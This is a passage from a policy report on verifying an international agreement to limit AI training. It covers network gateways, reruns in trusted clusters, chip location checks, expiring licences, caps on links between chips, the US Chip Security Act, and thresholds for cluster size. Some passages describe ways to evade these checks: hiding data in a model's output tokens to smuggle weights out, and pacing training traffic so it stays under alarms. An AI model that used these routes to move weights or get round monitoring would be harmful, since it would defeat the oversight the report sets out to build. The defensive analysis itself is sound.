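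An owner could try to hide messages in unimportant parts of the traffic, such as spare packet fields or the gaps between packets. The gateway overwrites the spare fields with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. Either side could smuggle information out if it chose the random numbers itself, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The owner also needs to know that the inspectors receive only hashes, so an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. As a result, neither side has to trust the other's processors.

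The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's answers. Small rounding differences make these slightly unpredictable, so each token (a word or part of one) can hide about 0.1 bits of information. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips at full load could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The example site, with a tenth of the chips, would need about 23 days. Software that makes the answers exactly reproducible could close most of this gap. Faked hardware failures could also carry messages, but only about a kilobit a day at a site with 200,000 chips.

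Cankaya and colleagues expect the design to work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. They estimate that a demonstration device, which nobody has built yet, would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would also make it harder to get the results of hidden training out of the site, but would not prevent the training itself. The gateway also depends on physical monitoring, because a concealed radio link or a technician with a storage drive would bypass it.

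### Rerunning a sample and switching off the rest

As in Shavit's design, inspectors test the declaration by repeating some of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest choosing the parts at random and rerunning them in a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors provide and guard its machines, and the owner controls what information leaves, so the inspectors learn little beyond whether the work passed. A match is good evidence that the declared code and data produce the declared result. But an owner may be able to fabricate training records that pass a simple rerun, so inspectors need further tests. They also can't rerun work that nobody declared, so they have to go back to the power and network records to look for it.

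When the records don't match, the cause may be a fault or an innocent mistake. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a temporary pause or impose partial penalties.

The MIRI draft goes further by requiring owners to switch off hardware if the technical body decides that the available verification methods don't give enough assurance. Inspectors must then keep checking that the hardware stays off, which is much easier than checking how a running chip is used and doesn't require access to any code. The requirement is expensive for owners, who may lose the use of thousands of chips.

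Two things weaken the power to order a shutdown. Under the draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, including decisions about their own sites. A government that expels the inspectors can also turn the chips back on, because a shutdown leaves them in working order.

### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six largely independent layers. One uses security features on the chips, and two use external equipment (network taps, and physical sensors such as power meters). The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that any fully developed layer could verify compliance by itself, so using several together would make cheating much harder. The human layers also protect the technical ones, because tampering with meters or chips would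 require staff who could reveal the plan.

Only the human layers could start at short notice. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around the chip features and external equipment until researchers make substantial progress. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could assign a forbidden run to a few loyal people and watch them closely, and fewer people will need to know about it as AI systems take over engineering work.

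The 2026 studies fill some of the technical gaps, but only with a simulation, tests on single chips and a gateway that has not been built. An agreement that began now would have to rely mostly on counts, seals, cameras, human sources and the option of switching chips off.

### Why fewer sites are easier to control

Many of these checks have a fixed cost per site, however many chips the site holds. US regulators, for example, station two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the same rule, a million H100s would need 20 resident inspectors if they were spread across ten sites and 2,000 if they were spread across 1,000 sites. That is almost three inspectors for each of the about 700 declared nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors.

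Larger sites don't make the measurements more precise, however. If inspectors cannot account for 5 percent of the computing at a site with 100,000 chips, the gap is equivalent to 5,000 chips on one fast network. If the same chips were spread evenly across 100 sites, the gap would be equivalent to 50 chips at each, which would be harder for the owner to use together.

Consolidation may also deter breakout, which is Scher and colleagues' term for a government openly abandoning the limits and trying to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. If the government's chips are in a few known places, other countries can see the preparations more easily and know which sites to disable.

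Consolidation also leaves the violator with large, ready-to-use clusters. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in hours, before any government could respond. Scher and colleagues chose that limit because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, so a dangerous run would probably have to be much larger. A run of 10^27 FLOP at the same site would take about ten months, which leaves time to act. Better training methods would shorten both times. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could delay a breakout by a decade or more, but prefer to keep the chips for their benefits and rely on monitoring.

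### Trade secrets and concentration of power

Companies have reason to fear inspections, because proving compliance means revealing their most valuable information. The MIRI draft requires a developer to give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data for any training run that needs approval. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in person. They may not take away data or storage devices, but they can still remember what they read.

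Hashes and trusted clusters could reduce this exposure considerably. The draft also allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. External devices add risks, since a manufacturer could build in hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, so both sides would have to examine the designs and take apart random samples. Because much of the protective technology is unfinished, the risk to trade secrets would be greatest in the first years of an agreement.

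The other objection is that consolidation gives too much power to whoever controls the sites. A government that knows where all the large clusters are, and can order them to shut down, could use that power to harm political opponents or favour certain companies. The draft mentions remote switches that would let the United States and China jointly disable chips whose use they cannot verify. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central infrastructure and monitoring for authoritarian ends.

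Scher and colleagues reply that the chips stay privately owned, and that cloud customers already routinely use chips remotely. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power with little public oversight. They suggest limiting the danger from the agreement itself through joint international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

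Keeping ownership of the chips resolves only part of the objection, because an owner who needs permission to move a chip or run certain work on it has lost much of the control that ownership normally brings. Joint control protects the United States and China from each other, because the council that holds the switches can act only if both agree. It protects companies and other countries much less, because they have no vote on the council unless it admits them.

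The comparison with unrestricted development is stronger, but it depends on superintelligence being likely to arrive soon without an agreement. A reader who doubts this will see a definite increase in government power weighed against a speculative danger. Even a reader who accepts it could prefer an agreement with a higher dividing line or weaker shutdown powers, and the reply doesn't show that these would be inadequate.

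The effect on the concentration of power also depends on the owner's size. The five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute would mostly keep their data centres where they are and admit inspectors. Universities and start-ups with a few dozen chips would lose more, because they would have to give up physical possession of their chips and depend on someone else's building to house them. A higher size threshold for requiring inspected sites would spare them this, but the authorities would then have to track their chips without inspectors on site.

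## How dispersed chips are tracked and restricted

Inspectors will not visit small owners, such as a university with 40 H100s in its own computer room, so the authorities must check remotely whether the chips are still there. Their main tools are location verification and attestation. An agreement could also limit what small owners can do with their chips, through licences that expire and caps on the traffic between groups of chips. All four methods need features that many of today's chips lack or do not use.

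### Timing a signed reply

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server in a known place picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key in the chip's register entry.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signal has to reach the chip and return within the measured time, so

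distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. A cautious verifier uses the higher figure because a cheater could send the messages by radio.

Say the university is 100 kilometres from the server. Through a straight fibre, the round trip would take 1 millisecond. But real cables take detours, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. If these delays add 3 milliseconds, the server measures 4, and the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 600 kilometres (300 × 4 ÷ 2). A circle of that radius has 36 times the area of one with a 100-kilometre radius.

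Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so an owner can't make a distant chip look close by interfering with the network. But delays may also keep an honest owner from proving that a chip is where it should be. Because congestion varies, the verifier can narrow down the chip's location by repeating the measurement and keeping the shortest time. It can also measure from several servers, each of which gives a circle that the chip must be inside, and see where the circles overlap. GPS is much more precise but easier to fake, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

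The timing method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A much less precise result is often enough for US export controls. For example, a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be on Hainan, an island in southern China nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

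A hybrid regime has the harder task of determining how many chips are together, because its dividing line between inspected and tracked chips depends on that number. A location check accurate only to within 20 miles places a chip somewhere in an area of about 3,200 square kilometres, twice the size of Greater London. If 25 owners in one city each held 40 chips, someone could gather all 1,000 in a single warehouse, and every chip would still seem to be at its registered location. Such checks can therefore reveal that chips have left the city or the country, but they cannot enforce the dividing line within a city.

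### What attestation adds

A timed reply shows only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. With attestation, the chip also signs a hash of its firmware, which a protected part of the chip computes at startup. The verifier compares this hash with that of the approved version. A mismatch means the chip isn't running the approved firmware, perhaps because someone has switched off the location feature.

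Attestation could also cover a chip's connections to other chips, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls verifiable cluster configuration. This would help a hybrid regime more than attesting a chip's location, because a signed list of connected chips would show directly that the university's 40 chips had become part of a group of 1,000. But the paper presents it as one possible approach that still needs research.

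Neither a chip's location nor its firmware hash shows what it is computing. The same approved firmware can support a chatbot for students or a forbidden training run, depending on the programs and data the owner loads afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be providing cloud services for a US company or working in a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

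Both checks also rely on the secret key, which someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying chips by their hardware fingerprints. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, which the verifier can measure once and check for later. In small-scale tests, the method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy.

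A register of millions of chips would be a much harder test. If even one chip in a thousand could pass for another, an owner with several thousand chips could probably find a stand-in for any chip it wanted to remove. Someone would also have to take the first measurement before a dishonest owner could swap the chips. This is easy at the factory but difficult for chips sold years ago.

### Remote checks compared with visits

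CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from October 2026, is a broad comparison of ways to find out where exported chips are. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They looked at five methods:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes GPS, the timing method described above, and guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to

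The assessment required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the timing method met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The CSET researchers then compared the cost of the two successful methods, physical inspections and timing, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results, and warns that timing has serious limitations.

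IAPS separately estimates that software-only remote checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 30 H100s.

These results offer some support for a hybrid regime, since they support the idea that sending inspectors to every small owner is a poor use of money. But the simulations deal with smuggling, and Feldgoise explains that export enforcement aims to find leads and disrupt large smuggling rings, since stopping all smuggling would be impossible. Under an agreement to limit training, the verifier has to show that the missing chips are too few to matter, and a method that finds the most chips per dollar can still miss too many. The opponent may also be a government with its own chip laboratories, which has far more ways to defeat a remote check than a smuggler does.

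Leads from tracking chips are useful only if someone has time to follow them up. In the United States, that is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose resources are so constrained that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An agreement that saved money on inspectors by tracking small holdings would have to spend some of the savings on people who can investigate in person when a chip fails a check.

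Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free program for monitoring chips in data centres, is the closest thing to remote checks in commercial use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use it to prove where their GPUs are, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The program combines server data with communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Those GPUs are only about 1 percent of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025.

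Many neoclouds would be above the dividing line in a hybrid regime, so they would have inspectors anyway. They also have a strong commercial reason to cooperate with their main supplier. The program may therefore show that the technology works at scale, but not whether thousands of small owners would keep it running.

### Licences that expire

An owner can defeat any location check by disconnecting the chip from the internet. The authorities then know that something is wrong, but they still have to find the chip. A licence that expires puts the burden on the owner instead, because a chip that disappears eventually stops working.

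In what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, the authorities sign a licence that allows a specific chip a certain running time or number of operations. The owner can load the licence by any route, including a storage drive, so the chip never needs an internet connection. The chip checks the signature and counts down its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence, and the authorities can require a location check or a visit before issuing one.

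How well this works depends on how long each licence lasts. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a thousand H100s need about 29 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. With 30-day licences, someone who gathered a thousand freshly licensed chips could finish the run shortly before the licences expired. With seven-day licences, the chips would stop about a quarter of the way through. But shorter licences mean more work for honest owners, and a week-long technical failure at the licensing office could shut down every small owner's chips.

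The chip also needs a counter that its owner cannot reset, and it must resist attempts to forge a licence or bypass the check. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licensing mainly for a future in which the risks of AI justify it, or for dealing with less trusted parties. They list protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

### Limits on links between groups of chips

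A cap on the traffic between groups of chips would help with the warehouse problem, which location checks can't solve. If every group of 16 chips had fast links inside the group but only a slow one to the outside, putting 60 groups in one building would not produce a good training cluster of 960 chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as "Fixed Set". O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could enforce the cap by encrypting their fast links, so that a chip outside the group could not join.

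The cap relies on training needing far more traffic than inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) illustrates the gap with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. During training, separate copies of the model have to share their corrections after every step. At two bytes per weight, the corrections come to 1.34 terabytes, which each group of chips has to send and receive about every ten seconds, at a rate of well over 200 gigabytes per second. For inference, a group of 72 chips that produces 10,000 tokens per second on each chip only has to send out the text, which takes about 1.4 megabytes per second, so training needs more than 100,000 times as much traffic.

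Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in a project that MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised. They used four Nvidia A100s in two servers and measured the traffic between the servers during different kinds of work:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 megabytes per second, continuously |
| Low-communication training | Peaks of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, with almost nothing in between |
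| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes per second on average |

The limit proposed from these results is 1 megabyte per second. An alarm at that level detected both the ordinary training runs and training with DiLoCo, a low-communication method in which the two servers exchanged results only once every 500 steps.

An owner might do better by sending the data more slowly. The DiLoCo run sent about 100 gigabytes in total, compared with more than 10 terabytes for the ordinary run. At a steady 1 megabyte per second, the DiLoCo traffic would take about 28 hours to send, rather than the almost four months needed for the ordinary run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, which an owner could avoid triggering by spreading the DiLoCo traffic over a little more than two days.

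The test model had only 8 billion weights, however, and the cap restricts large models much more. Sending one full set of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 at 1 megabyte per second would take over two weeks, and a training run needs many such exchanges. Unless low-communication training improves a great deal, the cap would make training a large model across groups very slow.

The cap is also much stricter than the MIRI draft's bandwidth criterion of 25 gigabits per second, or about 3,100 megabytes per second. Even the test's ordinary training runs would have stayed within that limit. If the two servers had been in different buildings, the draft could have treated them as one cluster only under its clause on chips networked to work on the same jobs. Such a connection is easy to miss when nobody is on site.

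Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their prototype is far from finished. The monitoring software runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily fake its reports. They estimate that engineers could deploy basic monitors in a couple of person-weeks, but a version that could withstand someone determined to cheat would need secure hardware. A group called Amodo has built a prototype that puts the limit on a separate network processor.

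The method may also miss some kinds of training that need less communication than the runs in the test. One is reinforcement learning, which improves a model through trial and error and consists largely of inference. Another is adapting a model by changing only a small share of its weights.

The cap would also cause trouble for honest owners, who have to load a model before they can use it. A model with 70 billion weights is about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and would take 39 hours to load at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or sending the model through a trusted server that checks it first. A large data centre could install such a server fairly easily, but thousands of small owners would need either thousands of servers or a service they could all share.

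### Chips that are already in use

Existing chips are a problem for all of these methods. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that new firmware could add location verification to many of these chips, and the feature could help against smugglers even if it is not fully secure. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise describes checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. But an owner who plans to cheat can refuse the firmware update.

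Scher and colleagues estimate that protection against a capable state will take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting old chips will take additional time. An agreement that came into force now would therefore have to track dispersed chips for several years with methods that its drafters would not trust against a government.

If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today will supply 15 percent of the total in two years and less than 1 percent in five. But under a fixed limit on training, the absolute number of old chips matters more than their share. The stock at the end of 2026 is probably more than 50 million H100-equivalents, and 1 percent of that is 500,000. An owner could exceed MIRI's limit by running only a thousand H100-equivalents for a month.

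Even a chip with all the required features will sometimes fail to respond. It may have broken down, its owner may have switched it off for the holidays, or a new firewall may be blocking the messages. If small owners hold 100,000 H100s in total and 2 percent don't respond on a given day, the authorities have 2,000 chips unaccounted for, which could include an illegal cluster of 1,000. They could look for patterns, such as many chips in one region going offline in the same week, but a careful cheat would remove chips gradually.

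An agreement could send inspectors to a random sample of silent chips and require owners to hand in any that have broken down. It could also require chips that can't support remote checks to go into declared sites, however few an owner has. This would be more secure, but it would put the heaviest burden on universities and small companies with old hardware, the owners a hybrid regime is supposed to spare.

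### The Chip Security Act

The first legal duty to track AI chips may come from US export law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among audits, location signals and other methods. One option is company attestation, a declaration by a firm that is much weaker than a statement signed by the chip.

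The committee's version has longer deadlines than the original bill, as Rehman points out:

| Requirement | Original bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism that can reveal diversion | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Companies must report failed checks and signs of tampering | 180 days | Rule due within 1 year |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
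| Stronger mechanisms become compulsory | Commerce had to require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks would be required by December 2027, and stronger ones might not follow until the end of 2030, if at all. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused these delays. Rehman also objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", so an owner could anticipate them and move chips beforehand.

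The Act would cover only part of what a hybrid regime needs. It applies to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It would not affect chips that stay in the United States, where about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up since 2022, or chips already abroad that never change hands. The Act would allow Commerce to record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it, but would not require it to. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would be a useful start on the register.

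The bill's supporters want to pass it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measure and two other chip bills. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Faisal describes the tracking requirement as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

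House Republicans then published the defence bill in a text dated 8 December. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes two of the bill's provisions. One limits shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to US customers. The other requires Commerce to refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. The report does not mention location tracking, so it doesn't show whether the bill includes the Chip Security Act. As of 9 December the bill had not become law, and no exporter had a duty under the Act.

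### Surveillance and remote shutdown

Chip companies have resisted compulsory tracking, arguing in part that it may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

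Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement. This makes it hard to argue that remote location checks are infeasible in general. The association's doubts are more convincing about owners who want to cheat, since a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its supply is about the easiest kind of owner to check.

Opponents also fear that a tracking feature could be used to spy on owners or shut down their chips. Nvidia has campaigned with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids all of these. It cites a clause under which the Act may not be read to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area.

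That clause is weaker than a ban. It would prevent the government from using this law to demand a kill switch, but it would not stop a company from building one or a later Congress from requiring one. The fund was also writing about a version of the bill older than the one from March 2026. The clause also limits the Act's use for verification, because a licence that expires is a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. The Act could therefore help to develop location checks for a hybrid regime, but not the licences that would help enforce them.

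A location check needs very little access to the chip. The chip receives a random number from a server and returns a signature, which reveals the chip's identity and approximate distance from the server but none of the owner's data. This exchange cannot switch the chip off. The danger is in the firmware that supports the check, because a manufacturer that can add a location feature through an update can add other features the same way, and a foreign customer has no easy way to know.

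China has taken this danger seriously. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and the two other bills to the defence bill, this time as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

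The suspicion also matters commercially. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. If they don't, customers may buy untracked chips from other suppliers, which would make a register less complete. An agreement that covered all manufacturers would prevent this, since Huawei's chips would need the same features. The United States would then worry about Chinese firmware as China now worries about Nvidia's.

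Both governments could reduce the risk by jointly inspecting the firmware and running the timing servers, and by requiring both signatures on every update. A location check could probably be acceptable on these terms, because it only requires the chip to sign a number. Licences are harder to control jointly. If both governments had to sign each licence, either could shut down the chips of the other's small owners by refusing, but if one signature were enough, a government that wanted to cheat could keep licensing its own chips.

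## Setting the dividing line by what a small cluster can train

Remote checks can show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A hybrid regime therefore has to assume that some owners below the dividing line will misuse their chips, so the line must be low enough that they could not train a dangerous model. Whether they could train one depends on how many chips the rules treat as one cluster, how fast those chips are, how long they can run before somebody notices, and how much computing a dangerous model takes, which changes every year.

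### What counts as one cluster

Under the MIRI draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by a fast link or working on the same job. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for a fast link at 25 gigabits per second, above the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. This threshold is low for AI hardware, since a standard server with eight H100s usually has a 400-gigabit network port for each chip.

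These tests suit a purpose-built cluster but give odd results for some everyday arrangements. Suppose three start-ups each rent space for one server with eight H100s in the same commercial data centre. None can use the others' chips, but on a literal reading of the tests, the 24 H100s form a covered cluster.

Or suppose a university has two such servers on each of two campuses. With a 10-gigabit link between the campuses, it has two clusters of 16 H100s, and the rules cover neither. If it upgrades the link to 100 gigabits, it has one cluster of 32 and must declare it, even if nobody ever uses the two halves together. The servers also become one cluster if the university keeps the slow link but runs a single training job on all four. An inspector can check locations and cables by looking at them, but has to know what the owner is running to apply the shared-work test.

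The draft also needs a measure of how much a cluster can do. There is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced processors, so Scher and colleagues count the speed of any chips that could train or run AI models. The first version measured only speed. In its notes, they acknowledged that memory also matters for training but judged it less important than operations per second. The revised version adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which is 16 times the 80 gigabytes in an H100.

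The table applies both limits to common eight-chip Nvidia servers. The A100s are the 80-gigabyte version, the H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the B200 belongs to the next generation.

| Hardware in one room | H100-equivalents | Memory in gigabytes | Covered by the revised draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 | No, exactly at both limits |
| Two A100 servers | 5 | 1,280 | No, exactly at the memory limit |
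| Three A100 servers | 8 | 1,920 | Yes, because of memory |
| One H200 server | 8 | 1,128 | No |
| Two H200 servers | 16 | 2,256 | Yes, because of memory |
| One B200 server | 18 | 1,440 | Yes, on both counts |

For some chips, the memory limit greatly reduces how many an owner can keep. The number falls from 50 under the first version to 16 under the revised one for A100s, and from 16 to nine for H200s. Hobbyists would still be well under the limit, since exceeding it would take more than 50 high-end gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

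University departments have much less room under the dividing line. A single standard B200 server exceeds it, so a laboratory that replaced an old H100 server with one would have to put the new machine in a declared site.

### How long a cluster needs

To work out how long a cluster at the line would need, Scher and colleagues assume that its chips work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and achieve 50 percent of their rated speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so each chip performs 9.89 × 10^14 useful operations per second. For 16 H100s, this gives

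10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or two years

Owners of 16 H100s could therefore reach the draft's threshold for approval with about a week of unmonitored training. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think models of that size pose little risk. They consider two years of continuous training somewhat impractical.

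The two-year figure depends on how well the owner uses the chips. With the 16-bit numbers and 40 percent efficiency assumed in earlier examples, the same cluster would need five years. Some newer chips, however, can do 4-bit arithmetic at about four times their 16-bit speed. If developers learned to train equally good models at that precision, 16 H100-equivalents of those chips would need only one year.

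The next table applies the MIRI draft's speed assumptions to the draft's own dividing line and to the licensing thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten list for the other two proposals with a cluster limit.

| Proposal | Line as written | H100-equivalents | Time to reach a run that needs approval | Time to reach a banned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 7 days (10^22 FLOP) | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) |
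| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | About 100 | 3 years (10^25 FLOP) | 320 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | About 1,000 | 4 months (10^25 FLOP) | 32 years (10^27 FLOP) |

MIRI's line is by far the lowest, but a cluster at that line would also need the least time to complete a banned training run. If Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre accepted a margin of two years, they could allow unlicensed clusters of about 16,000 H100-equivalents. The proposals therefore differ mainly over how much training is dangerous, and a negotiator who wants a higher dividing line first has to argue for a higher limit on training.

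### Is 16 far too low?

Existing laws suggest that a higher limit would be enough. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s would take 200 years to complete a run of that size. The models from such runs have not caused a catastrophe, so a limit under which a small cluster would need centuries to train one looks too strict.

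A critic could use this to propose a different line. Suppose the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a small cluster should need at least 50 years to match it, and better methods will make training ten times more efficient. The line would then be about 32 H100s, or 64 if they train with 16-bit numbers. This is only two to four times MIRI's figure, and it depends heavily on the assumed tenfold gain in efficiency. If the gain were a hundredfold, the same 50-year standard would put the line at about three H100s, or six with 16-bit numbers.

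The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also rejects setting a limit as high as the largest run that has turned out to be safe. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that nobody knows how much training a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher, would take. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also imagines an agreement taking effect one or two years after the paper was written, by which time 10^24 FLOP would produce a better model than it could at the time of writing.

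There are precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The MIRI draft is milder in this respect, since people could keep using models that exceed its limit.

Caution justifies a margin of safety but doesn't determine its size. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that need further study. The choice of 16 combines a guess about dangerous models with a judgement that two years is long enough. The case for a line this low therefore depends mostly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

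### How fast the line shrinks

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, through better model designs, training methods and data. This algorithmic progress matters for the dividing line because a cluster too small to train a dangerous model now may be large enough later, even with no added chips.

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly factor at two to six, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts it at three to 60. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues point out that, by Ho's estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of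 progress by itself.

If compute needs fall threefold a year, the line must also fall threefold a year to give the same protection. The next table starts from 16 H100-equivalents and shows how small the largest unmonitored cluster would have to become at three rates of decline. The 1.5-fold rate is an assumption about what strict limits on AI research might achieve, and the 20-fold rate is a recent estimate from MIRI.

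| Years after the start | 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.07 | Practically zero |

At the threefold rate, the line falls below a single H100 after two and a half years. At the 1.5-fold rate, this takes almost seven years, which is considerably longer but still short for an agreement that its drafters think might have to last decades. At the 20-fold rate, it takes 11 months. Scher and colleagues warn that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if such trends continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

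Negotiators could leave the line at 16 and accept a shorter warning time instead. After one year of threefold progress, 16 H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP model in about eight months. After three years at that rate, they could do it in less than a month.

### Why the estimates disagree

The 20-fold figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examines models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of benchmark performance, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and measures how fast the required compute fell. A weighted average of the results is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the paper forecasts around 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80 percent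 chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

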